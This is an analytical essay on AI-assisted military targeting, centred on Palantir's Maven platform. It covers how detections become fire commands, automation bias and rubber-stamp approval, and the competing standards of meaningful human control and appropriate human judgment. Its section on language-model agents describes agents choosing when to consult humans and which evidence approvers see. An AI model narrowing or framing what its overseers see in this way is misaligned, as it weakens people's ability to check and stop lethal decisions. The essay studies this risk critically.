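# Human Control and Human Judgment over AI Targeting Systems That Have No Fire Button

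## What does it mean for a targeting system to have no fire button?

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, matching a weapon to it and carrying out the attack. Armed forces now give much of the early work to artificial intelligence (AI). Software searches drone video and satellite images for vehicles and people, combines the detections with other intelligence, proposes targets and suggests weapons. Many of these systems have no fire button, meaning that they do not release weapons themselves. Another system or another person releases the weapon, or the release follows automatically once someone approves the target. The companies that build such systems, and the armed forces that use them, say that a person always makes the final decision, so human control is intact. Critics answer that a person who only approves a prepared strike may control very little of it.

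In an imaginary strike on a rocket launcher, a drone circles over a road and sends video to a command post. A computer-vision model, software that recognises objects in images, draws a box around a shape in the video and labels it "launcher". An analyst looks at the box and confirms the label. Software then ranks the aircraft and guns within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and shows the list on a screen. An officer picks an aircraft from the list, and a commander approves the strike. Software turns the approval into an order and sends it to the aircraft. The pilot releases a missile, the launcher explodes, and the drone's video shows the damage.

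Here the analyst confirms, the officer picks, the commander approves and the pilot releases, but software acts before each of them and supplies most of what they see. Such software already exists. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes similar boxes, rankings and strike orders in the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, which the data company Palantir builds.

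Soldiers call the sequence from detection to damage assessment the kill chain. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several armed forces' published doctrine into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back. Force is used only in the execution phase, but the decision to use it can begin in any phase up to that point. In the strike on the launcher, it arguably began when the box appeared on the screen, or even earlier, when somebody chose what the model should learn to recognise.

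### Two arrangements under one phrase

"No fire button" covers two different arrangements. In one, the software only recommends targets, and people fire by other means. In 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help find Russian targets and passed them to Ukraine as "points of interest", as many as 267 in one day, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. The Ukrainians fired with their own launchers and could choose not to fire.

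In the other arrangement, approving the target sends the order to a weapon. Rozouvan (2026) draws on conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026 in *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes. She writes that armed forces can automate parts of the company's platform to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects the firing circuit from the sensor to the "effector", the military word for whatever does the damage. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. A Palantir manager told her that the military customer chooses the degree of automation, within legal bounds. This is mostly a company's account of its own product, so it is better evidence that the connection works and is available than that any army relies on it in combat.

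Where approving a target also sends the order to fire, the software has no fire button only in a narrow sense, because the approval button does the same job. The process no longer includes a separate human decision to fire. That decision used to give somebody, often a different person with newer information, a second look at the target. A few minutes can matter a great deal if, for example, a bus is coming down the road.

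Some cases fall in between. A Palantir representative told Rozouvan that the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. How much of a decision the pilot makes depends on whether the pilot can see the target, knows why somebody chose it, and is allowed to decline without first proving a mistake.

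Whether a targeting system has a fire button depends on the whole arrangement of software, weapons and orders, and an army can change that without touching the part that finds targets. Blanchard and Bruun make a similar point with the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has two modes that use the same hardware. In manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. They also note experimental programmes that connect software that makes recommendations directly to fire control, so that it can cue a weapon automatically for the user.

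### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

Software that gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or actions to the people who decide is usually called a decision support system. Armed forces had such systems decades before the current wave of AI. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Diplomats have argued about autonomous weapons for more than ten years but have only recently turned to decision support, so Blanchard and Bruun set out to compare the two. Their main distinction is that autonomous weapons execute targeting decisions, while support systems inform them.

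| | Decision support system | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the targeting cycle | Potentially every phase, though help with setting goals is still more hope than practice | Mission execution only |
| Role in the decision | Shapes what a person sees; the person makes the particular decision | Applies a general decision that people made in advance |
| How a false identification does harm | A person believes it and acts on it | The weapon attacks, unless something prevents it |
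| When people make the legal assessment | While deciding on the attack, with the output to hand | Before they activate the weapon |
| Main worry | People rely on the output too much | People cannot foresee or control the effects |

The row on harm gives the main reason for considering support systems less dangerous than autonomous weapons. If a support system mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the mistake kills no one unless a person accepts it, whereas an autonomous weapon can attack without that safeguard.

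But the safeguard works only if the person might reject the system's recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun argue that two things make this less likely, speed and automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output even against other evidence. At worst, they write, armed forces end up using support systems as "de facto" autonomous weapons, with an operator who exercises "only nominal oversight" and passively approves what the system recommends. They cite Israel's Gospel as a system that could end up being used this way. It reportedly recommends targets in Gaza at high speed, with little friction between recommendation and attack, although a human still formally authorizes each strike. The risk they describe seems plausible, but how often it occurs is an empirical question that their comparison of system types cannot settle.

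### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists often describe the human role with three phrases about a "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches them to the Pentagon's categories of weapon:

- *In the loop* means that the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. The Pentagon's term is semi-autonomous.
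- *On the loop* means that the weapon can engage by itself while an operator watches and can halt it.
- *Out of the loop* means that the weapon, once active, selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

These are categories of weapons, so people who say that a recommending system keeps "a human in the loop" are borrowing the phrase, and it doesn't fit exactly. The Pentagon's wording depends on "selected", and it is unclear whether an officer who presses a key to accept a truck that software has nominated has selected it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, written with a Harvard law clinic, used a different test for the same category: whether force depends on a human command. The officer plainly meets that test by pressing the key.

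The larger problem is that the phrases describe only a person's position. One officer in Manson's book, whom Kraus quotes, recalled agreeing with Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A colleague might instead open the live video for each detection, notice a family beside one of the trucks, ask the drone crew for another pass and turn the target down. Both officers would be in the loop, but it would be odd to say that they exercised the same control.

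The label can rank people's control in the wrong order. Suppose a ship's crew switches on an automatic missile defence for ten minutes, over water they know is empty of civilian traffic, and understands exactly what the system will shoot at. Although the crew members are only on the loop, they may have decided more about what the weapon hits than the officer who accepts detections in quick succession. Human Rights Watch had recognised part of this by 2012, when it counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. It cited a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured lethal autonomous robots but wrote that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

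### Authorization and control

The distinction between formal authorization and substantive control is more useful than asking whether a human is in the loop. *Formal authorization* means that a person with the required authority approved the strike, regardless of how much they examined. *Substantive control* means that a person's understanding, time and power to refuse made a real difference to who or what the weapon struck. A log file can be enough to prove formal authorization, but proving substantive control requires some knowledge of what the approver saw, how long they had, and what happened to officers who refused.

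The gap matters because the laws of war require judgment as well as approval. Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. For the launcher on the road, somebody has to consider whether it is a launcher, who is near it, and whether a further check is possible before the missile leaves.

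Governments disagree about how much the person must contribute. Many states and campaigners favour "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 (2016) coined. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the circumstances. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay on the US position, reports that at talks in Geneva in March 2026 more than 70 states backed a binding rule requiring meaningful human control or something close to it, while the US delegation rejected the word "control" altogether.

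The human control and human judgment camps are closer on this question than they sound, because neither uses a fire button as its test. Article 36 starts from the premise that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in any substantive sense. The Congressional Research Service explains that the American standard of human judgment requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

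### What the two sides claim

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, gave the makers' view in a 2026 BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished. He said Maven is a "support tool" and "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision". If he is right, Maven does not raise the central fear in the debate about autonomous weapons, which is that a machine will kill without anyone deciding to kill.

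Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says that his people once spent 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analysing it. Software that reverses those shares could leave more time for judgment, and CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. This argument rests on what the interface allows a user to do, and an army could equally spend the saved time on more targets. Critics can also be fairly faulted for sloppy argument. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that objections to one type of military AI often do not apply to another. For example, they think the worries about weapons that steer themselves only over the last stretch to a target mostly concern reliability and mistakes, whereas support systems raise a wider set of worries.

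Yet the critics' best material comes from the same paper. Wood and colleagues argue that software that nominates targets may let people offload the choice of who might live or die, in a way that software for sorting intelligence need not. Even where humans make the whole decision, the way a recommendation appears on the screen can incline them to accept it. Although an approver can reject what the software shows, they can hardly weigh what it has left out. On this view, whoever selects and frames the targets has made most of the decision before the approver sees them.

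Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature from a group that tracks civilian harm, shows how this could happen in an openly fictional strike. A phone enters a building that an army is watching. Software translates a text message from it, finds the words "launching soon" and triggers an emergency procedure. The phone's owner, Christo, has a risk score of seven out of ten, and the system classes everyone at seven or above as a member of the opposing army. The analyst cannot read the dialect, the translator is away, and the emergency procedure leaves three minutes to review the evidence. The analyst skips part of it and confirms. The analyst could have refused, but somebody else had set the threshold at seven, and the translation that made Christo look dangerous also cut the time available to check it. Because the story is fictional, it cannot show how common this is.

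The critics' argument also applies to armies without AI, where staff prepare targets for commanders to approve. Few people would say those commanders decide nothing, yet if framing by others were enough to make a decision meaningless, most military decisions would have been meaningless long before Maven. The critics need to show that software makes a difference. The difference is probably that a staff officer can explain why a particular truck is on the list. With software, nobody may ever have made that judgment about the truck, because the designers set a rule for all trucks and the approver had only three minutes to decide.

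Mosley's position also has a gap, because Palantir can vouch for an approval step in the workflow but not for what anyone does there. When the BBC asked him about commanders under time pressure who might order their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's output, he said this was a question for Palantir's military customers, who decide "who gets to make what decision". That is a reasonable division of labour for a supplier, but at least one of those customers describes the product differently. Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven is a weapons system.

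Both sides could accept that a person approved every strike. They disagree about whether the person at the screen would notice a wrong recommendation and be able to stop the strike in the time available.

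## How does a detection become a fire command?

How much the person at the screen can notice or stop depends on what the software has done before a recommendation appears, and on how much of that work the person can see. The best-documented example of such software is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for the Pentagon, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. Its final output is a fire command, a machine-readable order that names a target, a location and a weapon. A gun, launcher or aircraft can carry out the order.

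The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to search drone footage with AI. The search models were of little use on their own. Pirate Wires' *how the military is using palantir* describes a Palantir conference in March 2026 where Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained why. According to Stanley, the models could recognise cars and people, but units still ran their targeting on whiteboards, PowerPoint slides, chat and email. "The real issue is workflow," he said. Maven now puts the whole sequence, from sensor to strike, into one program. Most public knowledge of that sequence comes from demonstrations, company documents and officers who helped to develop it, so it is a better guide to the design than to how people use it in war.

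### Feeds and detections

Maven starts with data that other systems collect. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts once had to consult these on separate terminals, and sometimes on printouts. Putting them on one map helps, but software then has to match reports that describe the same object. If it gets this wrong, it can show one rocket launcher as two, or attach a launcher's radio signal to a bus.

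Computer-vision models then search the images and put a yellow box around each potential target. They can find only the kinds of object that people trained them to find. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which did much of the work of turning Maven into a targeting tool, concentrated on twelve kinds, according to the Field Artillery Association's *White Papers*. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps and its contractors built the platform, notes that users can select which algorithms to run and set filters to limit what the software passes on.

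An analyst who reviews only a model's detections can reject a water truck labelled "launcher", but cannot catch objects the model missed. Nobody is going to check everything the models pass over. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. The software can miss civilians as well as targets. If it misses a bus parked behind a launcher, every later step may rely on a map that doesn't show the bus.

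Kraus reports that detections in Project Maven's early deployments were wrong more than half the time, although during one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Those models are years out of date, so their error rate is a poor guide to today's. Accuracy also varies with conditions, and soldiers told Probasco that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed. It is encouraging that the soldiers noticed and the developers improved it, but these soldiers had developers on call and worked with them in regular cycles of testing and repair.

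### From a label to a target

An analyst next accepts or rejects each detection. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer with the corps, describes the routine as it stood in 2023. (BAS-T is the part of Maven that searches satellite images.) Detections appear on the whole staff's screens at once, and the imagery analysts and the artillery intelligence officer work through them together. Their decisions also serve as feedback for improving the models, so an analyst who hastily accepts a wrong label may both contribute to a mistaken strike and make the next version of the model less accurate.

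Accepting the label establishes only that the shape is a launcher. To decide whether it is a target, the staff check it against three documents that the commander approved earlier. The high-payoff target list names the enemy equipment most worth destroying. The target selection standards set how accurate and recent a report must be, and the attack guidance matrix sets how and when to attack each kind of target. So the commander decided how to treat launchers in general, perhaps days before, and the officer at the screen decides whether this launcher fits that decision. Armies worked this way long before AI, but candidate targets now arrive faster.

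If the launcher fits, the officer sends the target to a Maven tool called Target Workbench, which holds the nominated targets in order of priority. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes a demonstration in which Stanley moved a detection into the targeting workflow with a "left click, right click, left click". An officer who has not studied the target makes the same clicks as one who has studied it for an hour.

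Officers can catch mistakes at this step. The corps's Field Artillery Association paper reports that combining signals with imagery made the intelligence officer better at telling real equipment from decoys, though it gives no numbers. An officer who doubts a label can switch from the satellite image to the radar or the drone video without leaving the program. But Maven also restricts data and adapts the display according to each user's role and clearance, as Probasco explains, so the person who approves a strike may not see everything the analyst saw. Doubt is also easily lost, because an analyst who is two-thirds sure presses the same key as one who is certain. Unless somebody writes the doubt down, the next person sees only that the analyst accepted the detection as a launcher.

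### Choosing the weapon

Once a target is nominated, the software takes in the target's position and the state of nearby aircraft and launchers, then returns a ranked list of options for striking it. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls the tool the Asset Tasking Recommender and lists further factors: the most suitable ordnance, how each aircraft is loaded, and where friendly troops are.

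The case for automating this step is strong. Sandboxx relays an F-16 pilot's account that in earlier wars in the Middle East, jets could circle for hours awaiting a release order while staff searched drone feeds, maps and lists of available weapons across eight or nine separate systems. Staff spent much of that time searching rather than deliberating, so an army could automate the search without losing any judgment.

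The user can pick any option, but the order of the list may well influence a busy officer's choice. Neither description lists expected civilian harm as a ranking factor, although CSIS notes that the platform can show where civilians are. Suppose a jet with a large bomb can strike the launcher in four minutes and a drone with a small missile can strike it in nine. A list sorted by time puts the jet first, even if there are houses beside the road. An officer who notices the houses can still choose the drone.

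Out-of-date fuel or ammunition figures produce a bad ranking, but somebody will probably find out when the crew reports that it cannot do the job. A misidentified target is harder to discover this way. The recommender does not check the identification, so if a water truck has been mistaken for a military target, it will still find the fastest weapon to strike it.

### How the order leaves the software

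For artillery, Maven sends the target to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the Army's established computer system for directing guns and rockets. Soldiers then use AFATDS to generate the fire mission for the unit that will shoot. In *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024), a warrant officer describes this link on a deployment. Five soldiers at an air base in Qatar, sitting beside a Maven support engineer, checked the software's detections against the commander's objective and could pass them digitally to the brigade's fire control element in Jordan.

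For aircraft, Maven can publish the target as a "track" in the message format of the Link 16 network. A track gives an object's location. It is not yet an order to attack, and somebody in an air operations center normally still has to assign an aircraft.

The corps tried both routes in January 2023 during Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which it developed Maven. The software detected training equipment in North Carolina and Nevada. Chabrier-Montijo's team sent targets to an artillery brigade's AFATDS in Nevada, and the brigade fired live rounds. The team also published a track through an air operations center, and a B-52 dropped live bombs on the range in North Carolina.

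The link that Palantir's staff described to Rozouvan is shorter, because the message goes straight to the aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to release the missile. The staff gave it as an example of an automated strike "that works", and Rozouvan understood from them that some European armed forces are further ahead than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically. A direct message could remove the separate decision in the air operations center, or merge it with the approval on the Maven screen. The pilot would then be the only person who could stop a strike after approval.

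A fire command has to include the information the weapon needs, but it can leave out the reasons for the attack and anyone's doubts about it. Unlike some pilots, a rocket crew tens of kilometres away cannot look at the target and has to trust the coordinates.

These handovers used to be slow. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in December 2020, passing a target digitally to the unit that would fire took 743 minutes, an officer of the corps told a 2024 conference, according to MeriTalk. By 2024, he said, the same pass took less than a minute, C4ISRNET reported. By late 2025, a rocket-launcher unit was receiving targeting data through Maven while it loaded its launcher onto a transport plane, the Department of War reports. The 743 minutes and the one minute measure how long target data takes to reach the shooter, not how long anyone spent thinking about the target. The twelve-hour delay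 left plenty of time to call off a strike, though nobody designed it as a safeguard.

After the strike, the user watches the result on the same surveillance feeds, and Maven can store the damage assessment. Video of a burning vehicle shows that the missile hit what was in the box, but it may not show whether the vehicle was a launcher. If the analyst who accepted the label also assesses the damage, they could record a mistaken strike as a success, and later analysis could treat that road as a hiding place for launchers.

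### What language models add

Everything described so far can run on computer vision, databases and sorting. Palantir has since added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, through a layer it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Claude, made by Anthropic, was the first model to power these tools on classified networks, before a dispute over Anthropic's terms. Company documents that CSIS reviewed describe one tool that analyses documents a user uploads, and another that provides assistants with access to an organisation's information and software.

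Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. Palantir showed roughly this in a 2023 demonstration of planned features. An analyst typed questions about the battlefield, received proposed courses of action and advanced parts of the plan in the same window. In March 2026 the company published an example in which an AI agent received drone detections and recommended next steps.

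Summaries and pattern analysis carry the familiar risk of leaving out important information. A one-paragraph summary of forty intercepts may omit the one in which villagers arrange to meet on the road at noon. The reader can check the originals if there is time and some reason to suspect an omission.

A proposed course of action is harder to check than a detection. An analyst can check whether "this is a launcher" is true by looking at the picture, but no picture can show whether "strike the launcher now with the jet, then watch the road for the crew" is right. That proposal depends on a reading of what the enemy intends, a choice of objective and a view about how much risk is acceptable, so it can be a bad plan even if every factual statement in it is correct. To judge it properly, the officer would have to think of options the model did not offer, such as waiting until the road is clear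 or leaving the launcher alone.

### Agents that choose the evidence

In the workflow described so far, software fills in steps that people laid out, but a language-model agent can lay out some of the steps itself. In such an agent, a language model breaks a goal into tasks, uses other software to carry them out, checks the results and repeats the process until it classifies the goal as met. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that such agents move initiative and interpretation from people to software.

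Initiative here means deciding what to do next without being told, including when to ask a person. In an older system, somebody decides in advance when the system must ask, for example by requiring human review below a certain confidence level. In Davidovic's example, an agent has a record of tree shade altering the colour of this type of vehicle. It might then proceed at a lower confidence than usual, or send another sensor to check. Either choice may be sensible, but the agent makes it without a person. Davidovic points out that even where programmers have written explicit rules about when to consult a human, the language model may be what interprets them.

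Interpretation means deciding what mixed evidence shows. For example, a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number of trucks. An older system might display the reading with the highest confidence. An agent can conclude that the discrepancy itself is significant and build its account of the situation around that. By the time the officer receives the account, the agent has already made much of the judgment about the evidence.

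Davidovic sets a fairly modest test for human judgment, which must form part of an ordinary explanation of why this target was struck and not another. She thinks a final sign-off fails the test if an agent selected the evidence, and compares it to a prosecutor charging an innocent man because a police officer reported the matching gun but left out the alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the wrongful charge. She thinks the judgment that developers and commanders exercise beforehand can fail for a similar reason, since their intentions may no longer explain the outcome once an agent has devised its own sub-goals and revised them based on what it remembers. She also doesn't think people could supervise such an agent in real time without relying on more AI.

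The comparison with the prosecutor is persuasive about hidden evidence, but a prosecutor can ask for the whole file, which suggests a remedy. Maven's design makes it easier to see the whole file than the old printouts did. Her argument is therefore strongest when there is too much evidence, or too little time, for anyone to check the agent's account, and much weaker for a summary with three source documents attached. Investigators can also hold a police officer accountable for leaving out the alibi, but not an agent.

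Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far such uses have gone in practice. She found no public evidence, for instance, that Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its core. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, which she quotes, the Pentagon promises agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### Twenty people against two thousand

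The most quoted evidence of what Maven achieves is a staffing comparison from Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The earlier cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history, had more than 2,000 staff.

The comparison is good evidence that software can replace a lot of searching, copying and relaying. It is weaker evidence of how much labour was saved overall, because at least 21 companies helped to build the platform and the 20 do not include their engineers. More importantly, it measures efficiency, not how many targets each cell misidentified, how many civilians were near them, or how often anyone refused a strike. Scarlet Dragon builds up from simulations to live fire at practice targets, which have no civilians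 living beside them. Palantir's Chad Wahlquist, whom Sandboxx quotes, also changes the figure when he speaks of 2,000 intelligence officers becoming 20, as if all the staff saved were people who study targets.

Army leaders want to go faster still. Probasco writes that their goal is a thousand high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people in the cell decided separately and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds. If only five of them had the authority to approve, it would get 18. Some decisions need only a glance, but noticing a family beside a truck may take longer. Language models could add to the pressure. CSIS cites an anonymous official in Manson's book who credits them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

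In a simulated exercise in October 2020, the intelligence officer using Maven's satellite search produced targets faster than the staff who coordinate fires could handle them, so the corps had to slow the processing down. That was the cautious response, and an army under attack might hurry the staff instead. There is some room to treat difficult cases more slowly. Chabrier-Montijo describes a special review for sensitive targets, which the corps finished within two hours in January 2023. Two hours is quick for such a review but still a hundred times longer than 72 seconds.

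### The choices inside one strike

The table shows what the launcher does during a strike in which people still choose the weapon and release it. The approver is the person authorized to order the strike.

| Choice | Who or what makes it | What the approver can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of object the models can find | Commanders and developers, in advance | Nothing during the strike |
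| Which algorithms and filters to use | Users of the platform | Ask for a different search |
| Where a box appears | Computer-vision model | Reject a wrong box, but hardly notice a missing one |
| Whether the label is right | Analyst | Look at the image again, if time and clearance allow |
| Which kinds of target to attack, and on how much evidence | Commander, through lists approved in advance | Apply the lists, or ask for an exception |
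| Whether this launcher fits the lists | Intelligence officer and targeting staff | Turn the nomination down |
| Which weapons head the list | Recommendation algorithm | Look further down the list |
| Which weapon to use | Officer at the screen | Insist on another weapon, or on waiting |
| Whether to strike | The approver | Approve, refuse or ask for another check |
| How the order reaches the weapon | Maven, with AFATDS or Link 16, along links that people set up beforehand | Cancel, if the message can still arrive in time |
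| Whether to release the weapon | Launcher crew or pilot; nobody, where approval also fires | Call the crew or pilot, if there is one |
| Whether the strike succeeded | Analysts watching the surveillance feeds | Order a second look, too late for this target |

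## What do "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" require?

The person who approves the strike on the launcher makes only a few of the choices that lead to it. Whether those choices are enough depends on whether the standard is meaningful human control or appropriate levels of human judgment, which the United States uses. Both standards were written for weapons, so applying them to software that only makes recommendations takes some work.

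### A reply to a British promise

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, promised Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. His ministry's doctrine was less firm. In a 2011 note, the ministry described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorizes the attack. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal if the system properly applied the laws of war.

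In *Killer Robots* (2013), the campaign group Article 36 compared the promise with the doctrine and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group reasoned that a promise of human control excludes almost nothing, because somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission. It listed three requirements. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. They must also have information about the target area, the mission and the weapon's effects, and about "why any specific object has been suggested as a target".

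The requirement to know the reasons for a system's output makes the standard harder to meet with support systems than people often assume. An officer who sees the label "launcher" but cannot find out what it is based on does not meet the standard, even if the officer then fires the missile by hand.

Later that year, Article 36 pointed out in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats in Geneva, that the parts of an autonomous weapon need not be in one machine. A computer could use data from a surveillance drone to start a strike by a weapon elsewhere, with no person involved. On this view, a targeting program without a fire button can be part of an autonomous weapon if nobody intervenes between its output and the launch.

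By 2016 Article 36 had expanded its list to four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human judgment with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Richard Moyes, who wrote the paper, admitted that "meaningful" was open to definition and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would raise the same questions. He preferred "meaningful" partly because it is general and does not depend on context, and partly because it suggests human meaning instead of an administrative step. Critics are right that the phrase is vague, but its inventors meant it to start a negotiation.

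DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, sets out four other definitions. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wants the commander to be fully aware of the target area, take an active mental part in the attack, have time to deliberate and be able to abort quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, ask only for informed, conscious decisions, enough information to be sure that the action is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators. The other two definitions come from Article 36 and the Red Cross. Only Horowitz and Scharre leave out the ability to intervene once an attack is under way. All four definitions require adequate information, so an approver who knows almost nothing about the target meets none of them.

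Users of the phrase "meaningful human control" also have to specify what people should control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, listed the weapon, its critical functions and each individual attack as possible answers. The choice matters a lot for a system with no fire button, because an army can have excellent control of a missile but very little control over why a particular target was chosen.

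### Reasons and responsibility

None of these lists explains why information and accountability should amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to explain this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), borrowing the idea of "guidance control" that the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza had applied to everyday actions. Roughly, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would brake on seeing a child has this kind of control but would lose it during a seizure.

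Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over autonomous systems. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, *tracing*, requires that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understands what the system does and its moral significance.

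One way to apply tracking to a prepared strike is to change a fact and ask whether the result would change too. Suppose a family stops beside the launcher to mend a tyre. If the approver has live video and the power to refuse, the family's arrival can stop the strike. If the approver sees only a cropped picture from ten minutes ago, the strike goes ahead whether or not the family is there, however conscientious the approver is. A careless approver with live video may also fail to notice the family and approve a strike they would otherwise have refused.

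Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, thinks that tracking, the requirement that a system respond to reasons, demands too much. His office thermostat keeps the room at the 72 degrees Fahrenheit he wants. It cannot adjust for a visiting colleague whose medical condition requires a warmer room, yet he argues that it remains under his control. If the colleague falls ill, Wood is at fault for forgetting. He adds that international law does not require weapons to respond to reasons.

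The condition still makes sense for the person and the tool together, even though Wood is right that a tool need not understand anyone's reasons. Wood can turn up the thermostat if he remembers his colleague in time, but an approver who cannot see the family has no comparable chance to reject the strike.

Tracing requires more than a name in a log. Suppose only the developer knows that the model sometimes mistakes water trucks for launchers in dusty weather, and only the approver knows that villagers use this road to fetch water. Both are competent, but on a strict reading tracing still fails because neither understands enough to be responsible for the result. The army could fix this fairly easily by telling the approver about the model's errors in dusty weather.

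If the army doesn't, the blame will probably land on the approver. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, describes how this happened at sea. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The US transport safety board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli cites a report that nobody responsible for developing or installing the system had faced any known consequences. The Navy could easily identify the people nearest to the accident, but those people had not understood the system they were operating.

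### Why the American standard varies

The phrase "appropriate human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive does not cover software that only makes recommendations. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise enough judgment over whether and how to use force. Wood notes that, among other things, trained operators must be able to readily understand the weapon, see its status and follow clear procedures to switch it on and off.

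In 2016 the United States told the UN that the right level of human judgment varies. For example, a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, so the captain has to exercise judgment earlier, in deciding when and where to switch on the automatic defences. An air force that plans to bomb a house next week has days to find out who lives there. A rule that required the same amount of human involvement in both cases would either leave the ship unable to respond in time or require too little of the air force.

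When a standard varies with the circumstances, the armed force itself mostly decides in practice what is appropriate. This is especially risky with fast targeting software. An army that speeds up its targeting until each approver has eighteen seconds can call that appropriate to the circumstances, even though it created them. Moyes's preference for a general word over one that depends on context seems sensible here, though "meaningful" offers no protection either until somebody defines it.

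The two camps have come closer than their terms suggest. An Australian Army Research Centre publication quotes an Article 36 paper that listed "appropriate" and "human judgement" among the terms for the same or similar ideas. DiNapoli thinks the United States has sometimes rejected "control" because it read the word too narrowly, as manual control. He argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in effect, though in a disjointed way, and should adopt it openly for targeting, including for the software that develops targets. At minimum, he would require that a person keep "the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. Government experts in Geneva have also moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the two camps' terms.

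Still, the standards can lead to different conclusions. For example, a weapon with no radio link might circle over a stretch of front for six hours and attack any tank it detects. If the commander has studied the area, knows that the civilians have left and has chosen the hours carefully, this could well satisfy the American standard, because the commander has judged how, when, where and why to use force. But it would fail three of the four definitions of meaningful human control that DiNapoli compares, because nobody can call the weapon back.

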